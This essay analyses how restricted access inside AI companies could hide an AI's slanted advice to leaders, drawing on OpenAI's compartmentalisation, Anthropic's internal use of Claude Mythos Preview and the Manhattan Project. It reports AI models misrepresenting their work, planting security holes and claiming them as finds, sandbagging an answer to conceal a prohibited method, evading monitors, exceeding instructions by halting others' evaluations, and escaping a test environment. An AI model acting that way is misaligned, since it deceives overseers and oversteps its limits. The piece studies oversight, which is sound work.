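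Outside experts catch the misaligned AI in the slowdown ending because the writers decided they would, so the contrast between the endings doesn't show that experts would catch a real one. The writers also don't present the slowdown ending as a recommendation. The vote comes before the outsiders arrive, so the original small circle has to decide to bring them in. In both endings, the committee exists only because somebody broke the secrecy.

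### Fewer people with access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how leaders might use AI to seize power, describes another way a project could lose observers. In April 2025, many employees of AI companies could use the newest models. Forethought expects companies to restrict this access as the models become more dangerous, but chief executives could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use. Once AI can do AI research, companies may also replace the human researchers who would have needed access.

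These changes would also make it harder to notice an AI's own influence, which is a different danger from deliberate misuse. An engineer who has worked with a model for months might know that it tends to play down failed tests, and could warn an executive who relies on it. She can't do that if she has never used the model. If nobody monitors the executive's conversations with the AI, nobody can check later what it told him. Forethought wants information about capabilities and use to reach a significant number of employees, as well as officials, legislators from all major parties and independent experts.

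The two dangers can also combine. Forethought notes that leaders might attempt a coup with a secretly misaligned AI, and might hold power only until the AI took it from them.

### Objections to the forecast

Kokotajlo once thought openness would be harmful. He feared it would set off a race won by whoever cut corners on safety or used AI most aggressively. By 2025 he believed rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He also came to think that even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse so much power. He now favours telling the public what the systems can do and letting scientists study them, while keeping the models out of terrorists' hands.

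His argument about China is less convincing when applied to American rivals. In the comments under *Training AGI in Secret*, one reader doubted that US companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Publishing results and releasing models openly could show competitors which research to pursue and help them attract investment. Another reader replied that the important question is whether a company would spend more on safety if its rivals were further behind. If it wouldn't, protecting its lead does little for safety. The objection is also much stronger against publication than against a wider circle inside the company, because letting ten more employees see what the AI tells the leaders would reveal little to a competitor.

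Another objection is that large projects leak, as *AI 2027* assumes by including both spies and a whistleblower. But a leak to a foreign intelligence service doesn't help a company's board. A leak to the press can help, but it may come late, and it contains only what the leaker could see. In the story, the memo reaches the newspaper after Agent-4 has taken charge of the company's cybersecurity. Another comment under the essay suggested that industry insiders and investors mostly know what is going on, but that without a credible source, others can dismiss it as hype. Even well-informed rumours about a system's capabilities wouldn't reveal what it advises the chief executive to do.

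A third objection is that at least one leading company disclosed more in 2026 than the forecast would suggest. Anthropic published risk reports in February and April that discuss its internal use of AI, and in August it described the unreleased Model 2. This counts against the idea that a company will always hide its strongest system. However, Anthropic chose what to publish, and a description of a model doesn't let outsiders compare the model's advice with the decisions that followed. Companies might also become more secretive as they get closer to AGI, the period the forecast is about.

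### The forecast in October 2026

Most of the forecast covers dates that have not yet arrived. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps releasing new models until the end of 2026, and the silo forms only in January 2027. The writers also say that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Anthropic has already made heavy internal use of an unreleased system, Model 2, though it made the model's existence public. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for six months, which is within Kokotajlo's range, but that was before he wrote his essay, so it can't be used to test his prediction.

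The assumption that one company would dominate looks weaker. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of the year. Its scenario puts two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain, whereas *AI 2027* put the others three to nine months behind. Close competition gives leaders more reason to keep secrets and less time to investigate a warning. But it also means that experts elsewhere have comparable systems and might recognise a flaw common to those systems.

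In July 2026, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They would do this partly by forcing AI companies to be more transparent and by spreading power across more companies and countries.

The lack of any known secret AGI project is only weak evidence against the forecast, because outsiders wouldn't know about a well-kept secret. The prediction that leaders will ask AI for advice about nearly everything is just as hard to check. Satya Nadella's remark that he thinks with AI fits that prediction, but it doesn't show how often the AI changes his mind.

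## OpenAI's compartmentalized projects

OpenAI already runs some projects in a milder version of the silo that Kokotajlo described. In July 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing several people close to the company, reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", which limits information about a project to employees cleared to receive it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI rivals* (2025), the practice kept code, data and even conversations separate between teams.

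The report's example was o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI developed it in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, employees could discuss it in communal office spaces only if the company had cleared them for the project. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes even senior staff as walled off from one another, depending on the project.

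One person told the *Financial Times*, "You either had everything or nothing." The same person said the company later loosened this rule, telling more people what they needed to know while still keeping other things from them.

While o1 was still a tented project, The Information's *OpenAI Shows ‘Strawberry’ AI to the Feds* reported that OpenAI had shown it to the US government and was using it to develop another model, Orion.

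Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later, calls it "a very secretive place" in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) and says he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on. Employees communicated through the messaging service Slack, in a handful of workspaces with "various permissions", and the company guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely. Gizmodo described this as "strictly compartmentalized" information and "layered permissions", which is stronger than what he wrote.

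French-Owen also describes a lot of movement between teams. Three or four prototypes of Codex, the coding agent he worked on, were circulating before the company decided to launch one. When the Codex team needed help from experienced ChatGPT engineers, two arrived the next day. Executives regularly joined discussions on Slack. He never mentions tents, so the strictest rules may have covered only a few projects.

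### Why OpenAI tightened its security

OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up that work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which reproduces the opening of a *Financial Times* article, gives two reasons. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and DeepSeek did not comment. US authorities had also warned technology start-ups that China and other foreign adversaries were trying harder to get their sensitive data. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to a particular incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

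Preventing distillation is a weak reason for tenting. Someone who distils a model needs its answers, which customers can get, so restricting what employees know does little to stop them.

Preventing the theft of unreleased research is a much better reason to compartmentalize projects. GZERO Media reports that a hacker broke into an OpenAI employee forum in 2023 and obtained internal secrets. If each forum covers a single project, an intruder who gets into one learns about only that project. Insiders are a risk too. McKay mentions Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom the US Justice Department charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies.

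OpenAI's growth strengthens the case for limiting access to its research. French-Owen writes that the company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year, by which time he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. Few companies would show their most valuable research to 2,000 new employees. Theft could also damage oversight, because whoever stole a model could run it without the developer monitoring it.

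### What the board did not know

Tents limit what employees know about each other's work, but the people at the top of a company can also lack information. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired chief executive Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. He soon returned as chief executive.

In a May 2024 podcast interview, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Sam Altman, said that the board learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched and that Altman did not tell it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund (Transformer, *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left it with almost no way to know how well they worked.

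More testimony came out when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026. Toner said in a video deposition that she was used to the board not being informed about things, the Daily Journal reported. Another former director, Natasha McCauley, testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said that Altman was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She complained that he told different people opposite things, which they could discover only by comparing notes.

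Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, told Toner in 2024 that he was disappointed she kept returning to these issues. In a statement carried by Slashdot, he said an independent review had concluded that Altman's firing was not based on concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. He also said that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

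The review's conclusion is compatible with most of what Toner said. Her main complaint was that directors couldn't rely on what Altman told them, and Fortune (2024) reports that she rejected speculation that a technological advance had frightened the board. But *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the deployment of GPT-4 in India was one of the red flags that led to the firing, which fits less well with the review's conclusion.

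The trial gave both sides reasons to slant their accounts. Musk's lawyers used the former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. But Toner had made the same claim about ChatGPT two years before the trial.

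### Who oversees safety now

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions across its projects. Fortune (2024) noted that Altman would sit on it alongside Taylor and other directors, so the chief executive would help oversee his own company's safety. Morris (2024) reports in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that he left in September 2024, when OpenAI made the committee independent and gave it wider powers. Independence gives the members more freedom to object, but they still have to learn about the things they might object to, which was the difficulty McCauley described.

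The Information reported that Altman told staff in 2026 he had given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. In July the company moved its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. He told staff in a memo that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate than ever.

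In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, weeks after the company's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk.

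OpenAI disputes the *Financial Times* story, which the newspaper has not withdrawn. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts disagree about whether the team still exists, but in both, specialists divide the work by subject.

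TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) argues that no single team now has a complete view of these risks. It also gives the case for the change, which is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists inside the teams that build the models are closer to the evidence. Whatever the structure, someone at OpenAI could still stop work in August. The company slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber abilities, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks.

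Combining safety with research probably gives more safety staff access to the compartmentalized projects, where they can see what a model produces. But it also means they report to an executive responsible for research progress.

### Checking an analysis from inside a tent

These reports show conditions under which an AI's influence would be hard to notice, but none shows an AI shaping a decision at OpenAI. In Toner's examples, people kept information from the board.

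An employee outside a tent cannot see the model's output. She will learn about a launch because it is public, but perhaps only when it happens and without hearing the reasons for it. She may have useful independent evidence and not know that anyone needs it. An employee inside the tent can see the output and may be able to message an executive directly, but she has fewer people to ask for a second opinion. A director can act but may not know there is anything to ask about.

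Suppose a company with these rules has read 40 people in to a new model and must decide whether to launch it next month. The model ran most of its own safety tests, and it supplies the analysis for the decision, which recommends going ahead. The analysis rests on four premises:

| Premise | Who could check it | What might prevent the check |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed 96% of the dangerous hacking tasks | An engineer in the tent who has the test logs | Lack of time to rerun the tests |
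| The tests gave the model a fair chance to succeed | A cybersecurity specialist | She may be outside the tent |
| Customers will have the same tools as the testers did | The product team | It may not know how the tests worked |
| A rival will launch a similar model within six weeks | Perhaps nobody | Only the rival knows its plans |

The 96% figure would probably get the most attention, because it is a number and the people in the tent can verify it. But if the tests cut off every attempt after an hour and the model can work for days, the figure would be accurate but nearly useless. A cybersecurity team would know that serious break-ins take longer than an hour, and a team studying AI self-improvement would know how long the model can keep working. If each team reviews only its own part, neither sees the mistake. Under the reporting line OpenAI describes, the head of safety is the obvious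 person to connect the two facts, and if she doesn't, it may be nobody else's job to do so.

One advantage of being inside a tent is that people may be able to read the model's reasoning as well as its answers. When OpenAI researchers asked an early version of o1 for a brownie recipe with online references, its reasoning included the fact that it couldn't open web pages, but its answer still gave plausible fake links. Anyone who saw only the recipe would have had to try the links to discover that they were fake. Apollo Research, an outside group, also tested the model in the weeks before its release.

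A larger tent could also be worse at catching the flaw than a smaller one if its members have only partial access. Suppose noticing the flaw requires the model's analysis, the raw test results and the reasons for the decision. At the earlier 2% rate, 20 people who see all three have a 33% chance of catching it between them, while 60 people who each have a 50% chance of seeing each item have only a 14% chance. Companies don't grant access at random, though, and OpenAI's loosening may have brought in exactly the people its projects lacked.

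A company can also check some assumptions without telling anyone else about the project. It could ask an outside security specialist how long a serious break-in usually takes without explaining why. But she couldn't judge whether the model had held back during a test unless she saw the test.

For premises like that one, security is a strong reason to keep thousands of employees out of the tent, but a weak reason to exclude a few well-chosen people. If each person has the 0.5% chance of leaking assumed earlier, a tent of 40 has an 18% chance of a leak and a tent of 43 has a 19% chance. The three additional people could be a cybersecurity specialist, someone from the product team, and a director who could question the launch before it happened.

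## Claude Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, to staff across the company six weeks before announcing it to the public. It also published hundreds of pages about the model and Anthropic's safety arguments. This approach was almost the opposite of an OpenAI tent. The documents help show how much having many users inside a company would protect its leaders from slanted advice.

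### From first use to announcement

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, says the first early version became available for internal use on 24 February. That date marks the start of wide use; a small testing group must have had the model slightly earlier, because a 24-hour review came first. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and offered it only to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work. It decided against a general release largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

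Before the announcement, Anthropic shared early versions with some external pilot users and gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use, including Mythos Preview.

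Anthropic's February risk report, its main safety document from those weeks, doesn't cover the model. Anthropic wrote that it had considered all its models, including those it ran only internally, but it based the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report makes claims only about Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not Mythos Preview.

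Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires a risk report to cover an internal model if the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a critical post that quotes this rule, argues that the company missed its own deadline for discussing the model's risks. Whether or not it did, the rule leaves the first decision about whether a model qualifies to people who already know about it, and outsiders can't dispute the omission of a model they have never heard of.

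### The 24-hour review

With earlier models, staff could start using a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. The jump in Mythos Preview's abilities worried Anthropic enough that, for 24 hours, it kept the model out of agentic tools such as its coding assistant, Claude Code, and let only a small group use it. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Some checked whether the model was hiding its abilities or could evade safeguards. Security staff tried to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys. The team also replayed a week of real requests from staff to coding agents. It then combined the findings into a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before opening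 the model to wider use.

The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help with stealing weights or keys, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor flagging them, and it could do more reasoning without writing it down. It also misrepresented its work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it hadn't or knowingly submitting incorrect proofs. Such misrepresentation could affect a decision even if the model had no hidden goal. If a model claims to have run a check and a manager passes the claim on, everyone at the meeting will believe the check took place.

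Anthropic calls the review a coarse check and says it found the most concerning behaviour only during wider internal use. The worst failures were rare, so finding them would have taken many long sessions, which the automated auditor struggled to simulate convincingly. The deadline encouraged the team to concentrate on blatant problems. Anthropic also noticed that restricting the model to a few people conflicted with testing it across the range of settings where staff would later use it.

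This is useful real-world evidence that a small circle sees less of a model's behaviour. However, it mostly concerns reckless actions in computing tasks, and automated monitoring, rather than the extra staff, found some of the later cases. None of the assessments Anthropic lists for the 24 hours focused on advice to executives, though its fuller assessment did look for flattery and attempts to manipulate users.

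### More users, less attention

After the review, staff used the model for research, training, security and safeguards. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations for every user despite specific warnings to be careful. People notice a failure like that because it interrupts their work.

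Other failures would be much harder to spot from the result alone. In one case, the model accidentally found the exact answer to an estimation problem by a prohibited method. It then tried to solve the problem independently, and reasoned that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate. When asked to find security holes in software, early versions occasionally inserted one and reported it as a discovery. A manager would have seen a plausible estimate in the first case and a real flaw in the code in the second. Anthropic found cover-ups in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions and dishonesty like the planted holes in fewer than one in 500,000 outputs. It saw no clear cases of either in the final version.

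Staff also supervised the model less closely as it became more reliable, and Anthropic often gave it more powerful access than earlier models had. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but also probably the one that posed the greatest risk from misalignment. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide who puts clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs.

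Wide use raises the number of observers but could lower each one's chance of noticing a problem. In the toy calculation from the first section, a group of 200 noticed 98% of the time. If growing trust cut each person's chance from 2% to 0.2%, that figure would fall to 33%, below the 40% for a group of 25 whose members each still had a 2% chance.

### Fewer than 25 technical staff

The February risk report lists in a table the claims that its argument about sabotage depends on, with examples of what might undermine each one. One claim is that many forms of monitoring give visibility into the model's behaviour. Anthropic would doubt this claim if it deployed a new model in a setting where one of the listed risk pathways clearly applies and "fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful visibility" into what the model does.

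A head count supports the argument because staff have repeated chances to notice repeated sabotage, like the persistent slant in the toy calculation. Anthropic says a handful of clear attempts could lead it to remove the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. If each of 25 people had an independent 2% chance of noticing each attempt, they would catch at least one of ten attempts more than 99% of the time.

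The number 25 is arbitrary. On the same assumptions, 24 people would catch a single attempt 38% of the time, compared with 40% for 25 people. A definite number is still useful because a company can count its staff more easily than it can show that its oversight is "adequate".

Mythos Preview probably met the staffing condition easily. It was less likely to meet another condition in the same table, which puts the February argument in doubt if a new model reasons much better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic set that threshold at about three months of progress at the early-2025 pace, and later described the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as larger than the gap between earlier releases. It published a new risk assessment on 7 April, after six weeks of wide internal use.

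The staffing condition covers only an observer's first need, which is to see what the model does. It counts only technical staff, so it leaves out lawyers, executives' assistants and board members, any of whom might be better placed than an engineer to notice an odd decision.

The condition also applies to a whole setting rather than to each conversation. Suppose an executive privately asks the model whether it should run more of the company's experiments with less review. If hundreds of engineers are using the same model that day, the company meets the condition, even though the executive is the only person who reads this answer and the one it might mislead. If the model flatters executives about their plans but answers engineers bluntly about code, the engineers' good experience with it could be falsely reassuring.

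Asking more people doesn't help much if they can't answer the question reliably. In a survey for the February report, none of 16 technical staff thought that Opus 4.6, given better tools, would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR considered the survey weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample and its framing, and because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research.

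### Decision sabotage

The staffing condition applies only where a listed pathway does, so it covers advice to leaders only if one of those pathways does. The closest match by name is "decision sabotage within major governments", the last of eight pathways in the February report. This is the deliberate slanting of information described earlier, aimed at important officials.

Anthropic rates each pathway by how often a model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest action would be. It rates decision sabotage as high in frequency and moderate in complexity. The model would have to choose what to show officials and their advisers across many conversations without making its purpose obvious. The need for frequent misbehavior is reassuring, because a model that misbehaved that often would probably need consistent goals, and Anthropic had found no sign of dangerous goals of this kind.

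Anthropic gives three mitigating factors for governments. It doesn't rate the same danger for its own leaders, but the factors can be applied to them:

| Mitigating factor | Anthropic's rating for governments | How well it applies to Anthropic's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks goals that would make it try | Strong | Less well if a single piece of advice could settle a decision |
| Governments use the models in limited ways | Moderate | Poorly, because Anthropic uses them more freely |
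| Users may notice clumsy or inexplicable recommendations | Weak | Perhaps better, because staff know the model well, but not in private conversations |

The first factor is weaker for a company because steering it might take far fewer actions. Influencing a government could take months of slanted briefings to dozens of people, while a company's decision to give a model more autonomy might depend on one analysis. The February report rates this factor moderate instead of strong for every pathway that requires only infrequent misbehaviour. An occasional lapse at the wrong moment could be enough, and tests are less likely to reveal a tendency that rarely shows.

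Anthropic is also reassured that high-level government bodies such as legislatures are slow to adopt new technology, and that AI models don't have a public reputation for being highly reliable. Executives at an AI company will probably adopt their own models much sooner. But they also know more about the models' failures, which could make them harder to fool than a typical minister.

### The missing pathway

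None of the eight pathways directly covers advice to Anthropic's own leadership, even though the February report's general description of the threat includes a model that manipulates an organisation's decision-making. Two come close. One includes the false research conclusions described earlier, and the other includes attempts to persuade staff that suspicious observations are expected and not worth investigating. But Anthropic discusses both as threats to safety research.

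Those pathways would cover a leader who relied on a corrupted experiment, because the harm would begin in the research. They wouldn't cover a model that had accurate results but gave the chief executive a one-sided interpretation of them, or one that slanted its advice on budgets, launch dates or relations with the government. Under the table of conditions, Anthropic would reconsider its argument if a major government relied on a model heavily enough for the model to influence high-stakes decisions, but the table has no matching condition for Anthropic's own leaders.

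Anthropic says that the eight pathways on its list, together with others that involve similar risk factors and mitigations, account for the vast majority of the risk, though it doesn't claim that the list is complete. This is a reasonable answer to the danger of scheming, since a model without misaligned goals has no reason to manipulate executives in pursuit of them, but a weaker answer to flattery, which requires no hidden goal.

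Anthropic has also overlooked a source of risk before. It later acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web, and raised its rating for that earlier period from "very low" to "low". That mistake involved contractors' use of models without biological weapons filters, so it isn't direct evidence about advice to executives. But it shows why a gap in a list of risks deserves attention even when the company considers the list representative.

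The gap was also not an oversight in a single document. Anthropic (2025) had already listed decision sabotage in governments as one of nine pathways in a pilot report. METR's (2026) outside review of Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6 lists the same eight pathways as the February report.

### The April and August reports

The April update reduced the list to six pathways by dropping those that depended on outside use, because Mythos Preview had no general release. Dropping them makes sense where governments are concerned, but it removed the only pathway specifically about influencing decision-makers. The general threat description still mentioned influence on decision-making, and most of the model's use was now inside the company.

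In the update's section on what could change the assessment, Anthropic says it is likely to redo its analysis for new training runs that could plausibly change its conclusions. The section has no table of conditions and no minimum number of staff. This approach could produce a better assessment than a mechanical test would, but it gives outsiders less to check.

Anthropic relied partly on its staff's limited trust in the model. It said no critical part of its research process depended on Claude's work without human review, checks or other ways of catching errors. It thought a deliberately underperforming model was unlikely to lead the company to fundamentally wrong conclusions on projects that were at least one employee's main priority. That judgment may not cover an executive's quick question to the model. Anthropic also expected the protection from limited trust to weaken as models became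 more reliable.

Its conclusion also rested on evidence that the model had no dangerous goals. In a post about the April update, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questioned how reliably Anthropic's assessment would have detected a coherently misaligned model. Redwood also thought a Mythos-level model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so its criticism matters most as a warning about using the same kind of argument for stronger models.

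Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview's misaligned actions "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August it had raised its estimate of misalignment risk to "low", citing greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents didn't involve advice to leaders, but they weakened the general reassurance that Anthropic's argument about unlisted pathways depends on.

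According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report described a Model 1 as well as Model 2, and Anthropic didn't expect to deploy Model 1 widely even inside the company. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains and evaluates without intending to release. If only a small team used each of these versions, few people in the company would know how it behaved, so a minimum number of observers would matter more than it did for Mythos Preview.

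### Who can read the redacted text

The public also sees less of the risk reports than Anthropic's staff do. In February Anthropic removed several passages to protect intellectual property and redacted an entire appendix. In April it said it had removed text that could increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information without enough public benefit to justify it.

Technical employees and an internal Stress-Testing Team could read the redacted text. Anthropic promised to show it to some external reviewers too, and to ask all the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. It had followed a similar procedure for its pilot report in 2025, when METR was the outside reviewer.

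This arrangement is much more open than a tent. An engineer can read a redacted claim and object if they know it is wrong. But reviewers can check only what the report contains, and Anthropic's public accounts don't describe what its models tell its executives. Even an unredacted report might therefore do little to help an observer compare the models' advice with the company's decisions.

### Releasing a model outside the company first

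Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has proposed that companies deploy a model externally before internally, the reverse of the usual order. Part of the case for this comes from the analysis of Anthropic itself, which expects a substantial share of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to come from use inside the company, where models get powerful access earliest and could do the most to affect later AI systems. External users could find a model's faults before it gained that access.

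They couldn't read an executive's private conversations with the model, but they could learn and publicise its habits so that an employee or director would know what to look for in a memo.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on an AI Futures blog, argues that early public release looks good on most people's beliefs and values, unless they focus narrowly on human misuse over the following weeks or months. The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, and it didn't consider the model a significant risk of global catastrophe. Four months after internal use began, the company still hadn't released the model to the public.

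Misuse during those weeks or months is a serious objection in this case. Criminals could have used a public Mythos Preview to attack operating systems and browsers before anyone fixed the flaws it found. Because access was limited, the organisations that maintain important software had time to work on their defences. Customers would also have received the early, more reckless versions, and Anthropic had few measures for detecting sabotage in outside use.

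A strict version of the rule would also be hard to follow. A company has to use a model internally to test whether it is safe to release, and under the rule it could never use a model it didn't intend to release, such as Model 2. Companies could allow limited internal testing first, but they would then need to define where testing ends and ordinary use begins.

A less drastic option is to give selected outsiders access at the same time as staff, which overlaps with proposals for embedded evaluators. One reason to make that access extensive is that Anthropic received no reports of serious alignment incidents from its small pilot with outside partners, while its own much wider use produced a few dozen significant ones.

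## The Manhattan Project and the decision to use the bomb

Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to staff across the company, but few of them could see whatever the model told executives in private. The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, had a far wider gap between the number of people who worked on it and the number who took part in its most important decision. Many of its minutes, memos and diaries are now public, so historians can trace what the president knew.

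### A large workforce and a small circle

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, puts the project's peak workforce at 125,310, in June 1944. Because turnover was so high, he estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, close to one American in 250. Most of them built or ran the huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand people at most.

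General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, divided it into compartments. Every employee wore a badge showing their clearance level. According to the Nuclear Museum, construction workers and junior engineers generally had red or blue badges and learned only what their tasks required. Senior scientists had white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that many of the other workers found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

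It is harder to count the people who knew the project's purpose than the people who worked on it. If everyone at Los Alamos had known, they would have been less than 2% of the peak workforce, though some scientists elsewhere knew too. Scientists disliked the compartmentalization, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted on holding weekly colloquia, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*. But even a physicist who knew everything about the bomb's design usually had no part in deciding what to do with it.

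Most politicians knew less than the physicists. Atomic Archive reports that President Franklin Roosevelt discussed a possible bomb with his vice-president, Henry Wallace, in October 1941. Roosevelt told Harry Truman, a later vice-president, nothing about it. Truman had asked about the project as a senator leading an investigation of war spending, but Slavin's *When the president said yes to the bomb* notes that the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, refused to let him review it.

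House and Senate leaders knew the project was important. They hid its funding inside larger spending bills and told other members not to question it, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* describes how Congress authorised $800 million in 1944 without realising what the money was for.

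At least one congressman, Engel, was very angry that the War Department refused to give him any details about the project, according to a memo by Patterson (1945), a department official. Patterson and Groves went to see him, and Patterson told him that dictating a letter about the project to a stenographer had been indiscreet. Engel sat on a subcommittee that controlled military spending, so he had noticed the money and could reach people able to act, but he lacked the information to judge what the money was buying.

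### The plan Truman inherited

Roosevelt died in April 1945. On 25 April, Stimson and Groves gave President Truman his first full briefing on the bomb, and Groves used a back door to avoid the press (Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). In the report he had prepared, Groves put the power of each bomb at between 5,000 and 20,000 tons of TNT (Groves, 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). He expected the first to be ready in about three months and wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Truman therefore learned in a single meeting what the bomb was and what others planned to do with it.

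A small Target Committee of military officers and scientists looked for urban areas more than three miles across. The Interim Committee, which Stimson chaired, advised on policy. According to the Nuclear Museum, its eight members were nearly all civilians and included James Byrnes as Truman's representative. A panel of four scientists advised the committee: Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. The museum says the committee set up the panel partly to appease other scientists who were unhappy about using the bomb.

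On 31 May the committee agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". It also favoured an attack without warning. On 6 June Stimson briefed Truman on the committee's consensus, Atomic Archive reports.

The scientific panel saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, but it also recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the work before using the weapons, and asking them how to cooperate (*Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, 1945, reproduced by Atomic Archive). On 21 June the committee accepted military use and reduced the other recommendation to a suggestion that Truman mention a new kind of weapon when he met the Allies in Germany in July. A summary saying only that the scientists supported military use would have been accurate, but it would have omitted their recommendation to consult other countries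 first.

### How far the dissent travelled

At the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck wrote a report against a surprise attack on Japan (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*). They preferred a demonstration of the bomb, and they wanted an international agreement on nuclear technology backed by controls such as rationing uranium ore.

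Franck took the report to Washington and left it with an assistant after one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the secretary was away. Compton added a cover note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. The Nuclear Museum says it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) says it is unclear how much the administration discussed it. Compton, who had forwarded the report, also sat on the scientific panel, which did consider the argument. The panel rejected it, concluding that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender.

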